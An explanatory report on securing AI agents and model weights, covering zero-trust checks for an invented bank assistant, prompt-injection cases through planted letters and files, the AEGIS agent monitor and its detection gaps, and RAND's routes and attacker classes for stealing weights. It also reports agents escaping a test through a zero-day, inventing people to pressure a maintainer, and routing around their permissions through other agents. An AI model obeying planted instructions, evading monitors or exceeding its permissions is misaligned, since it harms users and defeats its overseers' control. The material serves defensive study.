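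A running model's endpoint needs to identify each caller. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public services from their tenets because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on strangers. They say some of the ideas can apply to registered customers, though. The bank's assistant could explain product terms to anyone but require a login before discussing an account. The bank should also keep each customer's conversation and stored data separate, so that a software fault doesn't show them to someone else.

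Before an AI assistant retrieves a document, the system needs to check that the person asking is allowed to read it. The assistant may connect to the document store through an account that can read every customer's letters. If the store checks only that account's permissions, any customer can ask for another customer's letters, and the only remaining protection is that the model might refuse. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program with more privileges than they have to use those privileges for them.

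The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the user asking. The document store should apply the user's permissions before passing anything to the model, because the model may repeat whatever it receives.

### One refund request, check by check

In the invented bank example, suppose a customer asks the assistant to refund a £30 fee. A zero-trust version of the system might handle the request like this:

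| Stage | Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The endpoint's gateway verifies the customer's password and one-time code, and looks for signs of a hijacked device | A stranger posing as the customer |
| Session | The policy engine approves access, and the policy administrator issues a token that names the customer and expires in 15 minutes | Someone reusing an old login |
| Model | The model server accepts requests only from the gateway and loads only signed weights | An intruder calling the model directly or replacing it |
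| Documents | The store returns the public terms and this customer's letters | The customer seeing other people's letters |
| Refund permission | A token service issues permission to refund this fee once, within two minutes | The assistant using the tool for something else |
| Payment | The refund tool confirms in the ledger that the customer paid the fee, adds up recent refunds, and pays only the account the bank charged | False claims, many small refunds and diverted payments |
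| Record | A separate service logs the customer, the assistant's version, each decision and the payment | Misuse that nobody can trace |

The refund permission follows a design in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). When someone gives an agent a task, the system creates a token that records who asked and what the task allows. The agent's software can exchange this token only for narrower, short-lived credentials, each for a particular resource and action. OpenAI also advises putting controls close to the effect they limit, so the refund tool enforces the payment rules rather than the model.

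The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an attack on a similar support system. The organisation gives an outside scheduling component broad access when the system starts, and an attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions it received earlier, so the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A permission that covered a single refund and expired after two minutes would give the attacker much less access.

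### A genuine agent with an attacker's instructions

Now suppose a fraudster gets a fake letter from a shop into the customer's file, with hidden instructions for the assistant to send the refund to another account. When the customer later asks about the fee, the assistant reads the letter. Every identity check passes because the customer and the assistant are both genuine. The customer is also allowed to see the letter, and the assistant is allowed to request a refund. The attack fails only because the refund tool rejects any account other than the one the bank charged.

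Besides training the model and screening its inputs, developers can clearly mark untrusted passages, a technique called spotlighting. In one benchmark that Anthropic cites, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. These rates are low, and newer models may do better, but a public assistant could face 100 attempts in an afternoon.

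These defences also do little when the malicious instructions come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files the agent could read and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

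**Task-specific permissions** reduce what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and amount may be within its payment rules, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. It should therefore have permission only to pay approved invoices, and should refer renewals to a person. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, similarly argues that a company worried about losing its production database should remove the delete action from the agent's tools.

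**Sandboxing** limits what the agent can reach, whatever its instructions. Passwords can stay outside the sandbox, where a separate program adds them to approved requests, so the agent cannot leak them. Clinton considers a list of approved outgoing destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because it stops a hijacked agent from sending data to a destination the attacker controls.

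One of Anthropic's own incidents shows a weakness in that argument. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, needed access to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own token, and assumes that approving an address gives permission to use every function available there.

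**Human approval** can stop an action that the rules allow but the user never wanted. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A sandbox that let the agent work freely within set limits cut requests by 84%. People can give the remaining requests more thought, especially if each one states the effect, such as "pay £180 to this account", rather than just naming a tool.

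The last defence is to limit which capabilities an agent combines. An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, takes in text that an outsider could have written, and can send messages or money out. The bank's assistant does all three. Removing any one of them blocks a whole class of attack. For example, an agent has little to leak if it never sees private data, and it can't leak what it does see if it has no way to send anything out. If an agent handles email and reads web pages, Clinton would let it write drafts but would require a person to review anything before it leaves the company.

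The bank could also have a model without tools read the letter and return only the date, amount and type of fee. An ordinary program would then pass those three fields to the refund tool. A date leaves very little room for a hidden instruction. The fields could still be false, so the ledger check remains necessary.

### Watching behaviour on a supercomputer

Agents are difficult to secure on high-performance computing clusters, or supercomputers. An agent working for a scientist usually inherits the scientist's access to several projects, reads files that other people can write to, and keeps an encrypted connection open to its model provider. An attacker can plant instructions in a shared data file that make the agent send another project's data over that connection. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks both the agent's identity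 and its actions.

AEGIS has four parts. The first turns the agent's task into a profile of allowed files, destinations, tools, running time and data transfers, and ties the profile to that job. The second runs on each machine, watches the agent's requests to the operating system, and sends a signed report every second. The third compares the reports with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. The fourth acts on violations by slowing the job, removing its file access, suspending it, or ending it and cancelling its credentials.

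Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four kinds of attack: instructions in shared data, instructions left by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. In a comparison using recorded attacks, three conventional defences each caught two of the four, and a method that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions.

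The half-second delay comes mostly from the reporting schedule, since the attacks began midway through a one-second interval. With reports every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds. Because AEGIS detects an attack only after it has begun, up to 519 bytes typically escaped first. That is a negligible part of a scientific dataset but more than enough to hold a password.

The detection rate also depends on the settings. In the controlled tests, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only when an optional list of known attack patterns, off by default, was turned on. Li and colleagues wrote the attacks, and nobody adapted them to evade AEGIS, so the result is closer to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 actions, so the earlier formula gives an upper bound of about 7% on its false-alarm rate. At that rate, a busy agent could face dozens of needless interruptions a day.

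The live tests ran on one machine, and the system assumes that the operating system and job scheduler have not been compromised. It also doesn't flag actions that the profile wrongly allows. Still, it can detect an authenticated agent exceeding its task, which identity checks can't do.

### The Five Eyes guidance and Anthropic's tiers

Six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, announced it on 1 May. Anthropic introduced its own framework later that month in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026).

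They agree on most of the engineering. Both call for each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, minimal permissions, short-lived credentials, isolation and detailed logs. Both also assume that some agents will misbehave or fall under an attacker's control.

Anthropic sorts its controls into three tiers according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), by a company that sells access-control software, summarises them:

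| | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic identity, short-lived tokens | Managed certificates; services verify each other | Identity keys held in hardware |
| Permissions | Fixed roles; refuse by default | Rules that consider context; temporary increases | A fresh decision for every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that shields data in use |
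| Records | Logs with an identifier for each request | Unalterable logs that follow work across agents | A full history that investigators can replay |

Anthropic calls the three tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so a supplier that promises "Advanced" security could mean either the second or the third tier.

The main disagreement is over which jobs to give an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider whether a simpler solution would do. Anthropic's framework allows riskier uses with stronger controls, and Pomerium lists national security among the uses for the highest tier. Clinton argues that refusing requests drives employees to connect agents secretly, so the security team can't see them or switch them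 off.

Clinton's concern is reasonable, but Anthropic sells agents and gains when companies adopt them. Its framework also comes with little evidence. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a commentary, accepts the engineering but criticizes Anthropic's paper for naming no authors and citing no sources. The government agencies have the opposite bias, because they would share the blame for a disaster but lose nothing when a bank answers its customers slowly.

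The agencies' detailed advice is less strict than limiting agents to low-risk work, since it recommends human approval for high-stakes actions. For moderate stakes, they suggest having several agents approve an action. That is a weak safeguard if the agents run on the same model, because one hidden instruction may fool them all, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined each other's attack.

The cautious position is better for the bank for now, because customers' letters are sensitive and the assistant can leave payments to staff. After testing, the bank could let the assistant do more and use the tiers to help choose which controls to add.

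### Testing the design from the inside

A system diagram can show an access check at every entry point even though a forgotten account can pass all of them. In an assumed-breach exercise, the bank gives testers a foothold and measures how far they get. Three starting points would test different parts of the design.

| Foothold | What the testers do | A serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's stolen login | Try to open other folders, services and dummy files | They open the dummy file beside the weights |
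| A poisoned letter in a test customer's file | Ask the assistant ordinary questions about the account | Test money or another test customer's data leaves |
| An untrusted model file that harmlessly contacts a test server if it runs code | Submit it to the training pipeline | The test server receives a message |

The testers should record what they reached separately from what they attempted, because the assistant may follow the letter's instructions while the refund tool blocks the payment. The letter test needs many repetitions, whereas a stolen login will usually open the same folders each time.

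They should also time the defenders. According to Pomerium, Anthropic's guide recommends measuring dwell time (how long an anomaly lasts before a person notices it) and coverage (the share of alerts that anyone investigates) before investing in other detection tools. Clinton cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. That figure covers incidents involving people, and an agent can do far more in a day than a person can.

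Timing should continue until the testers' access has actually ended. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave its credentials valid, and that cancelling its credentials may not stop work already under way. The testers should therefore try the old token again after the defenders report success.

Such an exercise can also reveal blind spots that the defences have created. Claude Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, which isolated the agent from the rest of the computer but also prevented customers' security software from monitoring it. Anthropic offers logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but acknowledges that they don't replace live monitoring.

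The bank should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, even if the permissions stay the same. In November 2025, Anthropic upgraded the model behind an agent that helped staff respond to technical incidents. The agent could read logs, post messages and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. After the upgrade, it found the cause of a fault while no human was present and asked another agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton regards the episode as a success for the controls. The episode also shows that an agent can do more through other agents than its own permissions allow.

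### Delay, complexity and adoption

Every check takes time, and somebody has to maintain its rules. In Li and colleagues' stress tests, monitoring made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower, although the central checking program used less than 0.06% of the processor's time. Those tests only opened or read files, so most real jobs would slow down much less. For the bank, a ledger lookup before a refund would add a delay that customers are unlikely to notice, but waiting for staff to approve the refund could take hours.

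Complexity is the more serious drawback. If the policy engine fails, legitimate work may stop, and if an attacker takes it over, they can approve their own requests. New security software also introduces new faults. In Anthropic's incidents, the components its engineers had written around widely used isolation tools failed, but the tools themselves did not. Claude Cowork also became unusable whenever its virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the planning component outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

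Controls that get in the way can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that users may turn to less controlled tools if legitimate work becomes too difficult. A good sandbox can reduce interruptions, as the 84% fall in permission requests showed.

Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and older perimeter defences while they modernised. The evidence that companies can adopt these controls for agents at scale comes largely from suppliers. Clinton reports that by July 2026 an internal agent was writing more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic, working in temporary virtual machines without access to production keys, and that a person reviewed the code before it took effect. This suggests that a company can use agents heavily under strict isolation, at least if it has many security engineers and a commercial interest in showing that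 it works. Clinton's account doesn't show how many incidents the controls would prevent at a smaller company, or what they would cost.

A smaller company can start with the controls that need the least new infrastructure. Before buying a policy engine, the bank could apply each customer's permissions to the document store and remove the contractor's access to the weights.

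## Who could steal model weights, and by what routes?

Removing the contractor's access closes one route to the bank's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 routes and sorts the attackers who might use them into five classes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later work on the theft of research ideas, reprints the five classes unchanged.

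RAND focused on weights because one set of files holds the result of all the computing, data and research that went into training. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, whereas running a stolen copy would have cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

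### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It also searched academic papers, security reports, official documents and press coverage for real attacks. RAND listed a route if its researchers found a documented case, if most experts who commented on the route expected it to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

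The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a calculated average, partly because some experts gave only ranges or comments. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, so some scores may depend on a few people.

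The experts imagined the target as an average technology company with basic, widely available security. If a route consisted of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed that the company had that defence. A frontier developer with better security should be harder to steal from than the scores suggest.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its classes operational capacities, or OCs. They describe operations rather than people, so a skilled gang's random attacks on thousands of companies belong in a lower class than the same gang's months-long attack on one target. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

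| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, but no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but already has access |
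| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, with the same state powers |

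The leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The budgets cover only what an attacker spends on the operation itself. A state that has already developed a way into a popular phone can use it again for very little, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the cost of developing an attack from scratch. The OC4 budget is about an eighth of the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so a successful theft looks cheap by comparison.

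### Nine categories of route

| Category | Routes | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to make a machine obey | The LastPass breach began with a media program on an employee's home computer, where a flaw remained more than two years after a fix came out |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of passwords, guesses them, finds them exposed, or turns a small foothold into wider access | A hacker got into Uber in 2022 by sending deceptive messages to chosen staff |
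| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the system that checks credentials, through weak encryption, a planted backdoor, faulty code or a stolen master key | In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites' identities, issued false certificates that exposed many Iranians' Google accounts |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a neglected copy or a weaker way to log in | A thief took a US official's laptop that held copies of 17.5 million military personnel records |
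| AI-specific routes | 5 | Exploits or tampers with machine-learning software, uses a prompt to make a model run code, or copies a model through its answers | A graphics-chip flaw disclosed in 2024 let one program read data, possibly including weights, that another had left in memory |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches a network that has no internet connection, eavesdrops, or reads signals that equipment gives off | The CIA used microphones below an Egyptian embassy to pick up emissions from a cipher machine |
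| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Gets hold of a device or enters a building, by anything from a planted USB stick to armed force | Attackers posing as night cleaners fitted keystroke recorders at a London bank |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromises a supplier's equipment, its code or the data it holds | Intruders reached the retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
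| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens or places employees, or gains influence over the company or its leaders | Cuba recruited the US intelligence analyst Ana Montes, who opposed US policy in Central America |

Almost all of RAND's cases come from outside AI. They show that the methods have worked against banks, intelligence agencies and large technology companies, but not that anyone has used them to steal a frontier model's weights.

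The four ways of running unauthorised code differ mainly in who knows about the flaw. Some victims have not installed an available update, and others are waiting for the supplier to finish one. A zero-day is a flaw the supplier does not know about, so no update exists. RAND reports market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million for a zero-day, so an OC2 attacker could spend a whole budget on the cheapest. RAND lists access to a large stock of zero-days as a separate route because several layers of protection may stop an attacker who has two, but an attacker with 50 may have one for each layer.

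Disconnecting a network from the internet protects it less than one might expect. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to be cut off. Side-channel attacks, which read signals such as power use or sound, are probably too slow to copy terabytes of weights, but they could reveal the key that decrypts them.

A real attack would probably combine several routes, and strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. The bank could check every login to its weight folder and still have the model stolen from a copy on an engineer's laptop. A defender can check every copy of the weights against the nine categories, including backups and files left over from training.

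### What the scores mean

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. These are eight of the 38 routes:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw that has a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
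| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large stock of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a trained candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible". It counts eight routes that are infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5:

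- planting a backdoor in a security product
- extracting a model from its answers
- side-channel attacks
- defeating electronic locks and cameras
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- an armed break-in
- placing a candidate
- gaining financial or legal leverage over the company

The full table of scores includes a ninth route, military takeover, which is feasible only at OC5. A company can reasonably leave these routes until later if it plans only for criminals, but not if it expects a state to target it.

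"Infeasible" is too strong a label for a score of 1, since the attack could still succeed one time in five. Each score also covers only one operation. If ten gangs each had an independent 10% chance, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time, so a company that many groups want to steal from shouldn't ignore a score of 1.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't yield them. Taking over a random laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count, but taking over one that leads towards the weights does. The score of 5 for social engineering at OC3 therefore means that a syndicate would very probably deceive somebody useful, but it is weak evidence of whether the syndicate would obtain the weights. Multiplying the scores along a chain of steps would not give the probability of theft either, because each score already accounts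 for the attacker's ability to carry out the steps that must come first.

The scores also take into account how willing an attacker would be to use each route. A large army could seize a data centre without much difficulty, and soldiers in Myanmar entered data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup. But military takeover scores only 2 at OC5, and RAND notes that it would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation. In a war, that score could rise even if the building's defences stayed the same.

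### Insiders and the experts' disagreements

The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that defending against them deserves a lot of effort. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. An insider may have little money or hacking skill but already has access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get.

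A loyal employee who would never knowingly help a foreign government could still do so if a recruiter lies about who they work for. RAND gives the example of an employee who thinks AI is advancing too quickly and agrees to help with a scheme that supposedly slows it down. Other employees cause breaches accidentally, by reusing a password or leaving a file in the wrong place.

One response is to let fewer people access the weights, but the experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. An insider stealing the weights must also get a very large file out of the building or across the network. Research knowledge is much easier to take, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human routes to it as highly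 feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The experts largely agreed about ordinary cyberattacks, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords and taking advantage of misconfigured systems. They disagreed more about physical break-ins, suppliers and spies, and most about side channels and large stocks of zero-days. They also agreed more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do. This is unsurprising, since states keep their best methods secret, but it means the scores are least certain for the most dangerous attackers.

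Most experts agreed that nobody knew enough about AI-specific routes to be confident. Their views on recovering weights from a model's answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The scores for that route, from 1 at OC3 to 3 at OC5, are a compromise between incompatible views.

### Leaks, intrusions and allegations

RAND's 2024 study lists one definite leak of a leading model's weights, and possibly a second. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on the public internet. A Mistral model leaked in early 2024, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access.

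Both leaks came through people who had permission to hold the weights, so stronger defences around the developer's own servers would not have prevented them. The developer would have had to share the files with fewer people or keep them on its own machines. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it restricted access in this way. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gave unreleased weights only to its partner Microsoft and let other customers use its most capable models through an endpoint.

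The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. A confirmed intrusion at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, came close in October 2026. On 6 October, the company found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first notice reported no sign that the intruders had reached customers' models or datasets. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day the intruders used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the initial attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money.

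In November, Fireworks confirmed that the intruders had gained access to some customers' incomplete model weights, as 林 (2026) reports in the Chinese-language *警惕AI資安風險*. "Incomplete" could mean part of a weight file, which may be useless on its own, or a model whose training is unfinished, which may run quite well. 杨 (2026) uses a word closer to "unfinished" in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Neither account establishes that the group copied a usable model.

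The weights may not have been the target. Both Chinese accounts link the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it, leaving the victim to pay for the computing. 林 cites research by Google's security teams that put the cost to a victim at up to $100,000 a day. Still, the intruders reached the weights, using routes in two of RAND's categories, credentials and the supply chain.

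Some reported incidents that sound like weight theft involved only querying a model. In 2026, outsiders gained unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. techyes' *Anthropic Claude Mythos breach humiliation* repeats Bloomberg's report that they guessed the model's online location using data from a breach at Mercor, a training-data company, and that one of them had access through contract work. They could send the model requests, but that did not give them its weights. US agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). RAND counts copying through queries as a route, but it doesn't involve taking a stored file.

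No theft of model weights by a state is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that could use a stolen model secretly would have good reason not to reveal the theft.

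### How AI-assisted hacking changes the estimates

RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific routes as ones whose nature could change very rapidly. It did not mark finding zero-days, but according to ThreatDown, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first used a zero-day to get out of their test. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests that month, an agent invented people to press a software maintainer as part of an attempted supply-chain attack.

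Neither incident measured an attacker's chance of stealing weights, so any conclusions about the scores are inferences. RAND defines its attacker classes largely by the number of skilled people, their time and their money. If agents can do much of the skilled work, one person with an OC2 budget may be able to attempt some things that RAND expected of ten professionals. RAND's score of 2 for OC2 attackers finding and using zero-days is probably too low for anyone who has a capable model without its safeguards. The scores for deceiving staff were already high, so AI may matter more there by increasing the number of attempts than by making each one more convincing.

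There are good reasons not to raise every score. Few criminals could run as many agents as OpenAI did. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, as US intelligence agencies did with Mythos. An agent also can't physically break into a site or work there as a trained spy, so the estimates for physical routes and placed candidates have changed much less. Even the 2026 RAND study is little help in updating the numbers, because its expert workshop took place in May 2025 and covered research ideas rather than weights.

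AI may also add to the number of insiders. RAND was considering people, but a coding agent with valid credentials inside a developer's network has similar access. Instructions hidden in a file might redirect the agent, though it can't be bribed, and it can act faster than a disgruntled employee. Developers should therefore include their agents when they count who can reach their weights.

Until someone repeats RAND's scoring exercise, a cautious planner could use the OC3 scores for OC2 attackers' software and password attacks, and leave the physical scores unchanged. This adjustment is based on judgement. The bank would then prepare for a lone fraudster who can search its systems for unknown flaws, though it has no reason to prepare for an army.

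## How can stored and running weights be protected?

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so protecting them starts with finding every copy. Developers make new copies throughout a model's life, and several stages require an unencrypted copy.

| Stage | Where readable copies exist |
|---|---|
| Training | In the memory of the accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic), and in any saved progress files that nobody has encrypted |
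| Research | Wherever staff load the finished model to study or fine-tune it |
| Storage | Nowhere, if the company encrypts the main file and every backup and keeps the key elsewhere |
| Transfer | Nowhere on the way, if the company encrypts the file or the connection, but possibly at either end |
| Inference (running the model to answer requests) | In the memory of every server that runs the model |

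Training produces multiple copies of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) report in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Developers therefore save checkpoints so that training can resume after a fault, and each checkpoint contains the weights at that point. Copies can spread further once researchers start using the model. Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

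Encrypting the stored weights file, known as encryption at rest, protects the weights if someone steals a disk or copies the file without its key. It doesn't protect them while the model is running, because the chip needs their actual values to multiply them by numbers from the input. Researchers have ways to compute on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. A server must therefore obtain the key and decrypt the weights before it can answer, and a busy service may keep them in memory continuously. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can read that memory, or request the key just as the server does.

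Encrypted copies of the weights also need guarding, because a thief can keep one until the key leaks or somebody finds a way to break the encryption.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND matches each security level to the attacker class of the same number and lists the minimum measures that a system at that level should have. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
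|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for staff who need it; a log of who opened the weights; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; keys in a dedicated management system; an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that prevent copying; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that shields weights in use; hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers of security |
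| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

These lists are informed estimates, and RAND describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted agreed much more about SL1 and SL2 than about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The SL4 measures are careful advice, but nobody has shown that adopting all of them would keep a state out.

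SL2 leaves out insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The bank could meet many of the SL2 requirements and still lose its model to a contractor with permission to open the folder.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few had started on SL4 and some were far behind. This was an informal judgement about companies that don't publish their security levels, and it is now more than 18 months old.

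### Fewer copies, and interfaces that hide the weights

At SL2, researchers may copy weights to another server if the copy meets the same security rules. The security team must either block copies that break these rules or regularly search the network for them. At SL3, staff can no longer make copies themselves. The weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't used for less secure work. Making another full copy, for example to open a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Their approval covers a fixed number of copies.

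Most people who work with a model don't need to read its weights. RAND suggests three kinds of interface that let them work without being able to copy the file:

- Staff can use functions that the security team has checked. A product engineer sends text and receives text. A researcher who is fine-tuning the model uses one function to run it forwards and another to send corrections back through it.
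- Staff can run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data may leave.
- Staff can run any code and produce unlimited output on isolated computers, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave.

Checked functions are the most convenient for routine work, but the checking has to be thorough. If a function returns even one weight per call, someone could call it repeatedly until they had all of them. The isolated room suits unusual research better, but it is expensive and hard to expand, and its security depends on people being unable to carry much out on paper or in their heads.

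These interfaces partly resolve the experts' dispute over how many people should have access to the weights. A company could let hundreds of researchers use a model through checked functions while only a handful administer the file. At the bank, the engineers who improve the assistant need its replies and test scores. An automated job can load the weights, fine-tune them and save the new version without any engineer having permission to open the folder.

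### Two-person approval and insider programmes

Somebody still has to administer the weights, and a two-person rule prevents that person from taking them alone. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect companies to require two people for sensitive operations on their most important models or the keys to them. Software can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is in the area that houses the machines.

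The two people could collude, so the NIST guidance behind the two-person rule suggests rotating the pairs. NIST also warns that waiting for a second person would be dangerous in some emergencies. It is therefore sensible to require two people to grant access but let either of them cut it off. Companies should also reserve the rule for rare events, such as making a full copy. Claude Code's users paid less attention as permission requests piled up, and a second approver who sees fifty requests a day would probably do the same.

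An insider threat programme is meant to identify risks before anyone attempts a theft. At SL3, RAND recommends that the company make employees aware that it monitors their use of the weights, and give them a way to report security risks. SL4 adds investor vetting and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues sort staff into five tiers by what they can access. The lowest tier gets baseline checks, while staff in the top two are also interviewed, along with their references. Monitoring intensifies with each tier, and people with the most access accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Personnel records can help because some insiders show a long pattern of resentment or conflict with colleagues before they commit a crime. Searching those records also intrudes on the privacy of many people who will never steal anything, so the guidance involves lawyers.

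The draft leaves open whether a private employer can vet people well enough to keep out a state's recruits, and suggests that governments may have to help. In a talk, Thiergart described US security clearances as too slow for the AI industry, so government help would probably need a new process.

Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders. The SL5 draft says a model might try to copy itself out of the network, but its first version has no measures designed specifically for that. Unlike interviews and background checks, restricted interfaces work on models as well as people, because they limit what any caller can get.

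### From measuring a machine to releasing a key

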